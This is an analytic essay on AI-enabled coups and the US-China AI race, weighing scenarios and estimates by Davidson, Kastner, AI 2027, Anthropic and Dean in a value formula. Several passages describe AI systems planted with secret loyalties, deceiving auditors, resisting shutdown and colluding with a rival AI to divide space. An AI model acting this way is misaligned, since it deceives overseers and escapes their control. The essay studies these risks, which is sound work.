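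The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They could have millions of copies of it designing weapons, hacking the robots the armed forces already own, or working out political strategies that their opponents couldn't match. They could also use it to arrange either kind of loyalty.

Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's explanation of military coups, from the book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince all of them that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A faction can win this way even if most of the army dislikes it. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

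A population that hates its new rulers can normally make a country hard to govern. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. Rulers who could replace strikers with AI would have less reason to give way.

A leader can also dismantle a democracy without using the military. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but are noticeably weaker against this slower kind. AI would make it easier, because AI systems loyal to the president could do the work of officials who would otherwise object or resign.

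A company taking this route would face obstacles that a president wouldn't. A president can openly claim the right to command the robots, but a company would have to keep its control secret for years, because anyone with a stored copy of the model could test it later with better methods. The company would also have to extend its control through hundreds of specialised military systems while the armed forces were checking them for foreign sabotage. But company leaders already have exclusive access to their best models, whereas a president would have to demand it.

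### A scenario in which a chief executive takes over

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes the company route in detail. Alex Kastner wrote it during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He uses the dates and speed of progress from AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same organisation.

The story begins in July 2027, when the head of OpenBrain, a fictional company, expects the government to nationalise it or regulate it out of existence once officials realise what AI can do. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he uses it to work out how to make all of the company's models secretly loyal to him. The plan requires disabling some monitoring systems and getting into several databases and computing clusters.

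In August he pretends to be investigating insider threats, which is believable because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. He persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. Copies of the AI then retrain OpenBrain's models on doctored data. Later that year the government sets up a committee to oversee the company and takes away his special privileges. This comes too late, because the AI that the committee depends on is already working for him.

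In one scenario, the president merges the country's AI projects into one under OpenBrain in 2028, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Rival companies insist on auditing OpenBrain's AI, but it is already capable enough to deceive the auditors. It plants hidden weaknesses in the military's autonomous weapons, promotes OpenBrain's chief executive on social media and sabotages his rivals. He ends up holding the real power without needing to stage a coup, and the president becomes a figurehead. When China wants to divide up Earth and space, its diplomats go to him first.

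The story depends on the assumptions that the AI ends up with the goals its developers intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that the head of that company wants power badly enough to take it. Kastner doubts the first assumption and sees a tension between it and the second, since developers who can't check an AI's goals will find it hard to know that they gave it the right ones.

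The same problem should worry the chief executive. A loyal AI and an AI that is using him until it no longer needs him would look the same from the outside, and Kastner suggests that this might deter some people. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection, Davidson was less reassured. He replied that a company could have much better tests than any outside auditor, so it could train its AI to fool the auditors and still trust its own tests.

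There is some evidence, relevant to Kastner's fourth assumption, that people in the industry have worried about each other. In an email made public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, warned against a company structure in which the recipient "could become a dictator". This doesn't show that any current executive wants to be a dictator.

### How likely a seizure is

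Davidson gave his best-known estimate in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from July 2025. In the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the risk in the United States was "10% or something" over the next 30 years, and about 2% from existing political trends without AI. In August he gave 10% again on AXRP, called the number "very made up", and said his figure for AI takeover was about the same.

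| Source | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Within 30 years | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | No period given | About 10% |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | No AI takeover | 2% to 20% |

In a rough explanation of his number, Davidson said it's fairly likely that only a few companies will have superintelligence, that little will constrain their leaders, and that the leaders will want somewhat more influence than they have. As a sign of this he mentioned Musk, who he says has altered the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views he likes. Davidson is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as instilling secret loyalties, or that it would work. He gave two such steps a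 40% chance each, which makes 16%, and treated that as close enough to 10%.

While explaining this, he wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a seizure could come from a company or from the government. If each route had an independent 16% chance, the total would be 29%. His reasoning supports a number somewhat above the one he gave, though the 40% figures are rough guesses. If both 40% figures were 25% instead, the total would be about 12%.

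Davidson's 30-year figure also covers every future, including those where AI never becomes powerful enough for a coup of this kind and those where misaligned AI takes over. The formula requires the chance of a seizure in futures where the United States leads, humans keep control, and the lead turns into lasting control. If half of all futures fell outside that group and contained no coups, the chance within the group would be 20%, double Davidson's figure. The AI Futures Project's range fits the formula better because it covers only futures without an AI takeover, but it leaves out seizures by presidents and groups of plotters.

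A very large lead would probably make a seizure of power more likely too. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is building the most advanced AI, and a country far ahead of its rivals might well have put its resources into one project. Nobody else, at home or abroad, would then have comparable AI to stop the people running it.

The United States is still less exposed than China. Davidson thinks autocracies such as China and Russia face a very large risk because their leaders already hold most of the power they would need. He would expect AI to cement the existing system in China, and he told AXRP that he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing this.

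### Who would control the world after a coup

Forethought's researchers worry that a coup in the leading country could lead to control of the world. Rapid AI progress might make that country extremely dominant over all others, and whoever had seized its government would gain that advantage.

Davidson doubts that a United States with divided power would use such an advantage to dominate everyone else. Many influential Americans are committed to democracy and trade and feel friendly toward countries such as Britain, where he lives. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep its price down. An American dictator could order all these companies to charge foreigners as much as possible and could use foreign policy to increase his own power.

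If Davidson is right, dictatorships will be more common in the futures that the United States controls than in those where it merely leads. Suppose the chance of a seizure is 20%, a dictator goes on to control the world's future 75% of the time, and a United States with divided power does so 25% of the time. The United States then controls the future in 35% of cases, and dictators account for 15 of those 35 points, or 43%. With the earlier scores of 0.8 for divided power and 0.3 for dictatorship, w(US) falls from 0.70 to 0.59. In the other 65% of cases the world gets w0, a future that no single country controls.

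This matters especially to people like Tomás B., who belong to neither country. Foreigners might do reasonably well under an American lead as long as Americans disagreed about how to use it. Davidson treats democracy as only a partial protection. He can imagine the United States selling India AI systems secretly loyal to American interests, or giving certain Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI to help them take power.

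### What a dictator's future would be worth

The score of 0.3 for a seized future is invented, and it could reasonably be much higher or lower. Kastner's story ends with peace, prosperity and better medicine. The AI Futures Project warns that things could go much worse, with severe brainwashing or genocide, or better with luck. It also thinks concentrating power makes humanity less likely to use the resources of space well or represent a range of values. On MacAskill's scale, a prosperous dictatorship of this kind could still score very low, for much the same reasons OscarD gives about a comfortable future under the CCP.

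The number of rulers affects the score. Davidson considers ten rulers much better than one, and a hundred better than ten, though he thinks all three would be bad. A group contains more moral views, has to argue before it acts, and is less likely to consist entirely of psychopaths. One ending of AI 2027 leaves power with an oversight committee, an outcome the AI Futures Project regards as less than desirable.

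Davidson also cares about the rulers' competence and openness to other views. He expects company chiefs to be more competent dictators than heads of state, but some company chiefs are dogmatic. Good advice from AI would help only a ruler who listened to it. He guesses that Donald Trump wouldn't change his mind about tariffs even if a very smart AI told him they were harming the American economy, and points out that a ruler could program the AI to agree with him.

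In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) suggests that one person's rule could be worse than rule by AI. He begins by comparing an average person with an average AI, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution, he argues, often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers train AI to be kind and honest and can watch its behaviour much more closely than parents or societies can watch people.

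However, a human or AI that took over the world would not be an average one. If an AI took over, at least part of its training would have failed, which suggests that the rest may have failed too. Davidson thinks this makes AI takeover look worse. But developers might give an AI good values and fail only to make it accept human control.

People who seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic or ruthless, and humans can be sadistic and vengeful in ways that Davidson thinks an AI probably wouldn't be. A dictator might become kinder once he no longer needed to hurt anyone to stay in power. But he might also make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, unless he took its advice.

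The weakest part of the argument in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is its reliance on today's chatbots. Davidson admits that companies will probably train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward getting things done more than being kind. An AI with the resulting drives could waste most of the future. He still leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but he published the essay as a rough note and asked for feedback. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that several people on the site had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

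The formula scores AI takeover at 0, so if Davidson is right, either a takeover should score higher or a seized future should score below 0. With a 20% chance of seizure, lowering the seized future's score from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces w(US) only from 0.70 to 0.65. A score of −1, for a sadistic ruler, would reduce it to 0.44.

### The dispute over "one tenth as bad"

Davidson made a more cautious claim when he introduced the coup report online. He wrote that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, there would be a strong case for working on the risk of AI-enabled coups, because so few people do.

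A reader replied that this didn't follow. The reader took "a tenth as bad" to mean that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value, while an AI takeover would lose about 100%. A human takeover might also prevent an AI takeover by ending the competition that causes much of the danger. Suppose a future with neither takeover is worth 1 and the risk of AI takeover is 30%. The expected value is then 0.7 without a human takeover and 0.9 with one that prevents an AI takeover. On these assumptions, a human takeover improves the future whenever the risk of AI takeover is above 10%.

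Finnveden answered that the two risks are correlated. He agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, but partly because the coup's success would be evidence that AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. If AI systems had taken over a country and then handed the power to the person who told them to, alignment was probably going well. If the risk of AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in the futures where a coup would succeed, the coup lowers the expected value in those futures from 0.95 to 0.9.

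Another participant thought a successful coup would be evidence of the opposite. Almost nobody wants a coup, and simple precautions such as audits and better security would make one harder, so a country that hadn't taken them had probably neglected alignment as well. A misaligned AI might also keep a human ruler in place for as long as he was useful to it. Finnveden replied that this was partly a question of definition. If the AI was bound to end up in charge, his argument worked only if that counted as an AI takeover from the beginning.

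Finnveden is right that the simple comparison fails, because it applies the average risk of AI takeover to futures that aren't average. But the answer depends on how much the risk in those futures differs from the average, which nobody in the exchange could say.

A failed or partly successful coup could also raise the risk of AI takeover. Finnveden pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and couldn't easily get people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. Davidson added that the plotters would be training AI to hide its goals and pass audits. In the formula, a greater chance of a coup attempt would therefore raise m(US) as well as lower w(US).

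### Racing China and the risk at home

Competition with China makes several of these seizures easier. It gives Kastner's chief executive a pretext for merging the country's AI projects, and in one of Forethought's examples it leads the armed forces to deploy robots too quickly. A president who wanted loyal robots could also cite the competition to justify deploying them.

Merging the projects might lengthen an American lead. Davidson guesses that it would lower the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI but raise the risk of one by humans, and Forethought advises governments to avoid merging them unless that is needed to reduce other dangers. On AXRP, Davidson said that a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the present situation, in which so little constrains the companies or the president. He prefers several regulated projects. Two companies could check each other's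 AI for secret loyalties, and the armed forces could have one company's system control a robot and let the other's shut it down.

In an earlier example, a policy that lowered the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 8%, with c at 0.5, was worth 0.004. The United States controls the future about 45% of the time there. If the same policy raised the chance of a seizure in those futures by two percentage points, and a seizure meant a loss of 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.45 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.0045. That is slightly more than the policy's gain from making a Chinese lead less likely.

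## What written scenarios for 2027 to 2032 give each winner

Some people who think about the AI race write scenarios that follow events month by month until somebody has a superintelligence. The more complete ones also describe what its owners do with the world. Anyone can turn a scenario into an estimate by checking who wins, whether the AI does what its owners want, and how the winner treats everybody else. For example, if the United States wins, its AI stays obedient, and a president uses it to rule for life, the scenario counts as an American lead. It doesn't get the 0 that the formula gives an AI takeover, and its score is whatever the reader thinks an American dictatorship is worth.

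A written scenario gives the value of a single future. V(L) is an average over all the futures in which L leads, so a scenario needs a probability before it can be used to calculate V(L), and scenarios rarely include one.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the starting point for several later scenarios. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

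In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. A Chinese company, DeepCent, has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and trails by two months. In September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, secretly starts working against its makers. The evidence leaks in October, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has a different ending for each choice.

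In the race ending, the committee carries on. The AI uses the competition with China as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely, and the American government uses it throughout the armed forces. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and sends probes to colonise space. This future scores 0 even though China never overtakes the United States.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and look for the problem. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build replacements whose reasoning they can read. OpenBrain loses its lead in time almost at once, but the president transfers most of the computing power of five rival American companies to it. That raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has, and it pulls ahead again. The leader can be careful in this scenario because it has so many more chips.

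DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, and the CCP convinces itself that an easy fix will work. It doesn't, and in July 2028 DeepCent's AI secretly contacts the American one, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray the country. The American AI gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest, while Beijing thinks it has signed a peace treaty. Around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the Party's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

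The American president had already rejected a compromise like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, choosing a strategy called "We win, they lose". People outside the United States do well materially, and poverty ends even in developing countries. But the American AI describes its long-term aim as filling the universe with utopian colonies for Americans and their allies, so how much anyone else gets would depend on who counts as an ally.

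The value of this ending depends mostly on whether the committee returns its power to Congress and the voters or keeps it for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both plausible. By then the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Members who favor democracy could expose a plot and bring Congress in. Members who broke the law while gaining power might fear what a superintelligent investigator would find if they gave it up. The invented scores used earlier were 0.8 for an American future with divided power and 0.3 for one where somebody seizes it. If the Chinese AI keeps a fifth of space and creates nothing of value there, the ending is worth 0.64 on those scores when the committee gives up its power and 0.24 when it doesn't.

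The team wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible, and added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome, so having two endings doesn't imply even odds. They say that the slowdown makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people could align AI, and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it. Someone who gives the slowdown a 30% chance, and the committee an even chance of keeping power, gets a V(US) of about 0.13.

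There is no V(China) to subtract from that, because China doesn't get an obedient AI in either ending. DeepCent's AI goes wrong largely because the company is behind and in a hurry. AI 2027 doesn't show whether a Chinese company with a comfortable lead would take more care.

### A Chinese lead that lasts a month

China gets ahead for a while in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This story reworks AI 2027 so that three American companies start 2027 within a month of each other in AI development and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then joins forces with DeepCent's AI. The United States falls behind China for the first time in November 2027 and recovers by December.

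The lead does not benefit the CCP, because its own AI is already conspiring with Agent-4, the stolen AI. Agent-4 spreads to more than a dozen other governments, and the two AIs gain control of drones and missiles in many countries. They then offer to divide space with Elara-3, the main American AI. The Chinese AI would get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to manage for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts, partly to avoid the deaths a war would cause. In the decades that follow, it helps overthrow the CCP, whose leaders realise too late that their AI has betrayed them.

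This future can score at most 0.25 on the formula's scale, even if people use their quarter as well as possible. If their quarter gets the 0.70 that an American-controlled future got in the earlier example, the score is about 0.18. Kokotajlo, who comments at the end, thinks the upheaval and the treaty come a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well, but he takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often when his team acts out the situation.

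The scenario is some evidence that a government stealing a rival's most advanced AI also takes on whatever is wrong with it. In this story, the theft succeeds only because the AI deliberately allows it. But China's lead comes from the theft, so the scenario is again little evidence of what would happen if China built the best system itself and kept control of it.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

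Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, also has two scenarios, but they end in 2028 and don't reach the division of space. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls on chip exports. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and Chinese companies sell AI mainly to a few autocracies. The United States can bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade from a strong position.

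In the other scenario, Washington does too little, and Chinese models trail American models by only a few months. China adopts AI faster, which shifts the economic and military balance in its favor. Its hackers get further into infrastructure in most countries. Cheap Chinese models, running in data centers built by Huawei and Alibaba, give Beijing influence over poorer countries.

America has the better models in both scenarios. The paper's introduction says that Chinese companies could end up "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they get no further than near-parity. The paper therefore compares a long American lead with a short one, which helps in valuing a policy but provides almost no information about D.

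One of Anthropic's three main reasons for wanting the long lead is that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition and mass data collection, and says that exports of such tools have helped autocrats elsewhere. Davidson's scenarios for an American coup also rely on AI replacing people in this way, so a longer American lead protects people from automated repression only if American democracy survives.

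The second reason is military. The paper says a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build something like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software weaknesses on its own, the CCP would have had first use of it.

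Finally, a close race makes companies hurry and governments reluctant to regulate. Besides CAISI's results for DeepSeek, the paper mentions that as of last year only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

The paper also says that calling the competition a race gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". It predicts an ongoing contest to shape the rules of a world full of AI. In the formula, this means a low c, the chance that a lead turns into lasting control. If c is low and w0, the value of a future that no country controls, is the same for both leaders, it hardly matters which country leads. Anthropic plainly thinks it matters a great deal, so for its view to hold, w0 has to vary with who leads and by how much.

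Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long American lead gives a takeover risk of 30% and a w0 of 0.60. Near-parity raises the risk to 33% and lowers w0 to 0.55, because more people live under governments they can't remove. The long lead is then worth 0.42 and near-parity about 0.37. The gap of 0.05 is far smaller than the paper's language suggests, but more than ten times the value of the small policy in the earlier example.

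Anthropic asks for tighter limits on chips, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and support for exports of American AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company said in February that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three measures, because each would either hold back companies that copy or undercut it, or help it sell abroad.

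The paper appeared while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip licenses and access to foreign data centers, and The Decoder says the timing was no coincidence. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centers abroad, but the Senate had not yet passed it. Companies that want to change a law normally time their publications this way. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its factual claims against other sources, but it has no bearing on whether AI makes repression cheaper. Transformer argues more broadly that the story of a race with China benefits the technology companies that tell it. It gives the example of Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell the new president that America must win the "AI War".

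Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding, who grew up in the church, compares the paper's confidence to religious dogma and identifies seven assumptions he considers unfounded.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper says 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away. But a slip of about a year is weak evidence against a prediction, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months after the paper were far more capable than anything available when Amodei made his forecast.

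Ding's argument about how quickly countries put technology to use is stronger. The more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics, long after the first impressive demonstrations. China also tends to adopt technology slowly. It has giant cloud computing companies, yet its businesses use the cloud at about half the American rate. Graylin's example of military planners using a model that was 20 months old also supports Ding's argument. If Ding is right, near-parity in models would not give China the advantage that Anthropic's scenario depends on.

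A newsletter reader who admires Ding's book objected that Ding barely considers AI improving very quickly by automating its own research. Ding addresses this in one passage, about OpenAI engineers who had AI write all the code for a product and then spent every Friday cleaning up that code. He expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to adapt. The OpenAI experiment involved three engineers and is weak evidence about systems that could do the cleaning up themselves. The history of electricity is a good guide to AI if people have to learn to use it, but a poor one if AI can reorganise factories on its own.

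Ding also rejects the choice between a democratic future and an authoritarian one. He argues that a Chinese company catching up in AI is a long way from repression becoming permanent around the world, and he thinks the paper repeats, in reverse, the old mistake of expecting the internet to spread democracy. He adds that the American and Chinese systems are not separate. For example, Perplexity, an American company, lets its customers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

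The objection that matters most for the formula is in a footnote, where Ding says he isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors can reduce the danger when capability is high. He also points out that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China on safety harder. Anthropic, by contrast, says Beijing is more likely to engage when America is far ahead. With the invented numbers above, lost cooperation would have to raise the takeover risk under a long lead from 30% to nearly 39% to cancel the gain from the controls. But three points of the original difference in risk were assumed, and without them the controls would gain only 0.035.

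### A Chinese win in 2035

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo Dean, 2025) describes a future in which China wins and its AI obeys. Dean, who also worked on AI 2027, wrote the scenario over three Sundays. He calls its endings especially weak but still considers it a very central version of what he expects.

The story splits in early 2033, after an American company has automated all its programming. In one branch, AI reaches superintelligence within months. The leading American company waits two months to work out how to make its AI love humans, then starts training because it fears that competitors have the same methods. The resulting AI loves people roughly as a child loves toys. It ends death, gets bored and leaves for other galaxies, which it turns into machinery for its own pleasure. About a century later it converts the Solar System too.

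In the other branch, superintelligence takes more than two years, because AI systems improve mainly by learning on the job. That favors the country with more robots, factories and researchers. By 2034 a Chinese company pays $500 for computing power that costs an American company $2,500. The two governments sabotage each other's projects, and China blockades Taiwan. China gets superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States four months behind.

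The Chinese AI takes charge of nearly a billion robots, and every month it doubles their number and the supply of drones and computing power. It builds air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders. Dean therefore assumes a very high c, since a four-month lead is enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Readers who found Aschenbrenner's chain of five steps too long have the same reasons to doubt this scenario.

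China's leaders then ask their AI for a plan. In the scenario's summary, China takes 95% of the galaxies it can reach and gives 5% to the rest of the world. In the full ending, the shares are 90% and 10%, and the 10% is more than a galaxy per person. Earth becomes a museum, and other countries, including the United States, keep their land.

The Chinese share follows a vision based on Confucianism and Daoism. The Party's leaders have a cult of personality, but they have little reason to control what people think, and most people live free and varied lives. An AI police force bans slavery, torture and attempts to build a rival superintelligence in both the Chinese and the donated galaxies. That would address Wei Dai's fear that a subculture could set up a private hell on a distant colony. Americans whom the AI judges to have acted recklessly or immorally before the victory lose their share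 of the galaxies but still get about a solar system each.

China's victory depends on chips. In Dean's scenario, China mass-produces fairly advanced chips with its own machines by late 2027, and nearly the most advanced by 2031. After talking to experts he became less confident, and now thinks there is only about a 30% chance of progress that fast. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

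The two can both be right, because Dean's crossover comes in 2034. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, China would probably need to steal the lead, as it does in the AI Futures Project's story, but if superintelligence takes until 2035, China has time to build a lead itself. The chance that China leads therefore depends on how long one expects superintelligence to take, which has nothing to do with the merits of either government.

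It also depends on whether Beijing wants to win a race to AGI. In AI 2027, the Chinese leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise the country's AI research. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and described a strategy that covers everything from chips to applications. Beijing could still change its priorities after a shock, as the Party does in both stories.

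### Why the branches can't be subtracted

Read quickly, these scenarios favor China. The table covers the endings that go as far as dividing up space.

| Ending | Who wins | Share of space people keep | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Misaligned AI, after an American lead | None | 0 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | United States | Most | Below 1 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | United States and two misaligned AIs | 25% | 0.25 |
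| Dean, fast | Misaligned AI, after an American lead | None | 0 |
| Dean, slow | China | All | 1 |

People keep the whole universe only in the ending where China wins. Subtracting Dean's branches from each other would give a large negative D.

Dean doesn't think China is any more likely than the United States to prevent an AI takeover, and he warns readers against drawing that conclusion. In his view, the speed of progress affects both who wins and whether AI takes over. Very fast progress favors the United States, which starts with more computing power, and makes AI harder to control. Slower progress gives China time to catch up and gives everyone more time to solve alignment.

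Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. The United States leads in 80% of fast futures and 30% of slow ones, and China leads in the rest. The takeover risk is 70% in fast futures and 20% in slow ones, whoever leads. The average risk is then 56% in futures where the United States leads and 31% in futures where China leads. Handing the lead to China would not reduce the risk in this example, because it would not slow progress.

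To get D from a pair of stories, a writer would have to keep the speed of progress the same and change only the winner. Dean's slow branch would need a matching story in which the United States wins in 2035 after the same decade of alignment research. The American AI in that story would be obedient, and D would depend on what the American and Chinese winners each did with the galaxies.

### What a Chinese-held galaxy is worth

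If value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, Dean's ending turns into simple arithmetic. Let x be the worth of a galaxy that China holds, on a scale where the best use of it scores 1. Assume that the rest of the world makes the best use of its 5%. The future is then worth

0.05 + 0.95x

This is 0.335 at x = 0.3 and 0.905 at x = 0.9, so the same scenario is a serious loss to one reader and close to the best possible future to another.

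| x | China keeps 95% | China keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.145 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.91 |

Dean's slip between 95% and 90% makes almost no difference at the high value of x. At the low value, going from 95% to 90% raises the total by about half. A reader who agrees with MacAskill might assign a value of 0.05 to a galaxy full of comfortable people who never learn how much better their lives could be. For that reader, slightly more than half the value in the 95% version comes from the galaxies that China gave away, so the size of the gift would be the most important thing to negotiate.

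OscarD expects that a future under the CCP would miss most of its possible value, which is a reason to choose a low x. Dean's description supports a higher x because he imagines people who are free to explore, under rulers too busy to interfere. He doesn't say whether those people would discover better ways to live.

The formula overvalues the rest of the world's share by assuming that it uses its galaxies perfectly. If a galaxy outside China is worth y and one held by China is worth x, the total is 0.05y + 0.95x. If an American victory would have made every galaxy worth y, the loss from a Chinese victory is 0.95 × (y − x). With y at 0.7 and x at 0.3, the loss is 0.38, compared with 0.40 if China had kept everything. The 5% gift therefore reduces the loss by a twentieth, and the rest depends on x and y, which people disagree about whether or not they have heard of Dean's story.

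Adding up galaxies also leaves out fairness. China has about a sixth of the world's people. If it divided its 95% among its citizens, each would get about 95 times as much as a person elsewhere. Some people would call that an outrage even if nobody lacked anything. Others will think that a person with a galaxy has everything worth having, so the shares don't matter. For them the score depends on how people live in both parts, and on whether it matters that most of humanity had no say in the division.

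### Kokotajlo's worry

Dean published Kokotajlo's opinion of the Chinese ending, which he had asked for. Kokotajlo called the ending plausible, perhaps the single most likely outcome, and the one to hope for, but added, "boy am I quite worried about much worse outcomes". Dean agreed that it could go much worse, but replied that to think a much worse ending more likely, one would probably have to believe something close to China's leaders valuing suffering for its own sake, which doesn't seem very likely to him.

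His reply is most convincing against the fear of a deliberate hell. It is less convincing about futures that are merely bad. Rulers who don't care about digital minds could create trillions of them to do unpleasant work, and nobody in charge would need to enjoy it. Rulers who wanted to punish old enemies might do more than take away their galaxies. And if the people in power fill space with monuments to themselves, x can be close to 0 without any cruelty.

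The two men may also disagree less than they seem to. When Dean's team ran a scenario-writing workshop, it asked participants for a story that seemed at least as likely as any other equally detailed one. That method produces the most probable ending, but the formula uses the average value across all possible endings. Suppose Dean's ending has a 60% chance and is worth 0.905, a bleaker one worth 0.2 has a 35% chance, and one worth −1 has a 5% chance. The average is 0.56. Someone could therefore accept Dean's story as the best single guess about a Chinese victory and still put w(China) more than a third below 0.905.

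## Why the same formula gives a large difference or almost none

Two people can use the same formula, agree on most of the facts, and still get values of D that differ by a factor of ten. The formula multiplies its inputs, so one extreme input can outweigh the rest. The table gives four sets of invented inputs, each resembling a view that someone in the debate holds, though none of these people has published such figures.

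| Case | m(US) | m(China) | c | w(US) | w(China) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Takeover almost certain | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.034 |
| Lead that fades | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| More careful rival | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.03 |

The fading lead row also needs a value for w0, the future that no country controls, which is set to 0.6 here. The other rows don't need one because c is 1 in them.

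Aschenbrenner's view is closest to the first row, the decisive lead. An American lead is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and a Chinese lead is worth 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The second row keeps his opinion of the two governments but adds something like Yudkowsky and Soares's view of AI takeover, which cuts D to about a sixteenth. CNAS and Jeffrey Ding, who doubt that a lead in AI turns into control, are nearer to the third row. In the last row, an American-controlled future is somewhat better, but the Chinese leadership is more likely to stop a dangerous AI. The June 2026 essay on a Chinese win takes roughly this view.

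Three of the four results lie within 0.05 of zero. People who hold any of these three views could say that it hardly matters who wins, but they would want different policies. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain wants both countries to stop. Someone who expects the lead to fade would put the gain from eliminating the takeover risk at 0.12, more than twice the gain from an American lead. Someone who accepts the last row has no reason to want China further behind.

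"Much better" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a ratio or a difference. When takeover is almost certain, an American lead is worth 0.04 and a Chinese lead 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The American lead is nearly seven times as good, but the difference is only 0.034.

This estimate depends far more on how quickly a lead fades than on whose laboratories are safer. Starting from the decisive lead, setting both takeover risks to 0.2 lowers D only from 0.56 to 0.48. Lowering c to 0.1 instead, with w0 at 0.6, reduces D to 0.11.

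It is harder to get a negative D from the same starting point. If the takeover risks change to 0.5 for the United States and 0.3 for China, D is still 0.26. If the two futures change to 0.5 and 0.4 while the risks stay as they were, D is 0.13. Only both changes together make a Chinese lead better. In general, a Chinese lead is better when

(1 − m(US)) / (1 − m(China)) < v(China) / v(US)

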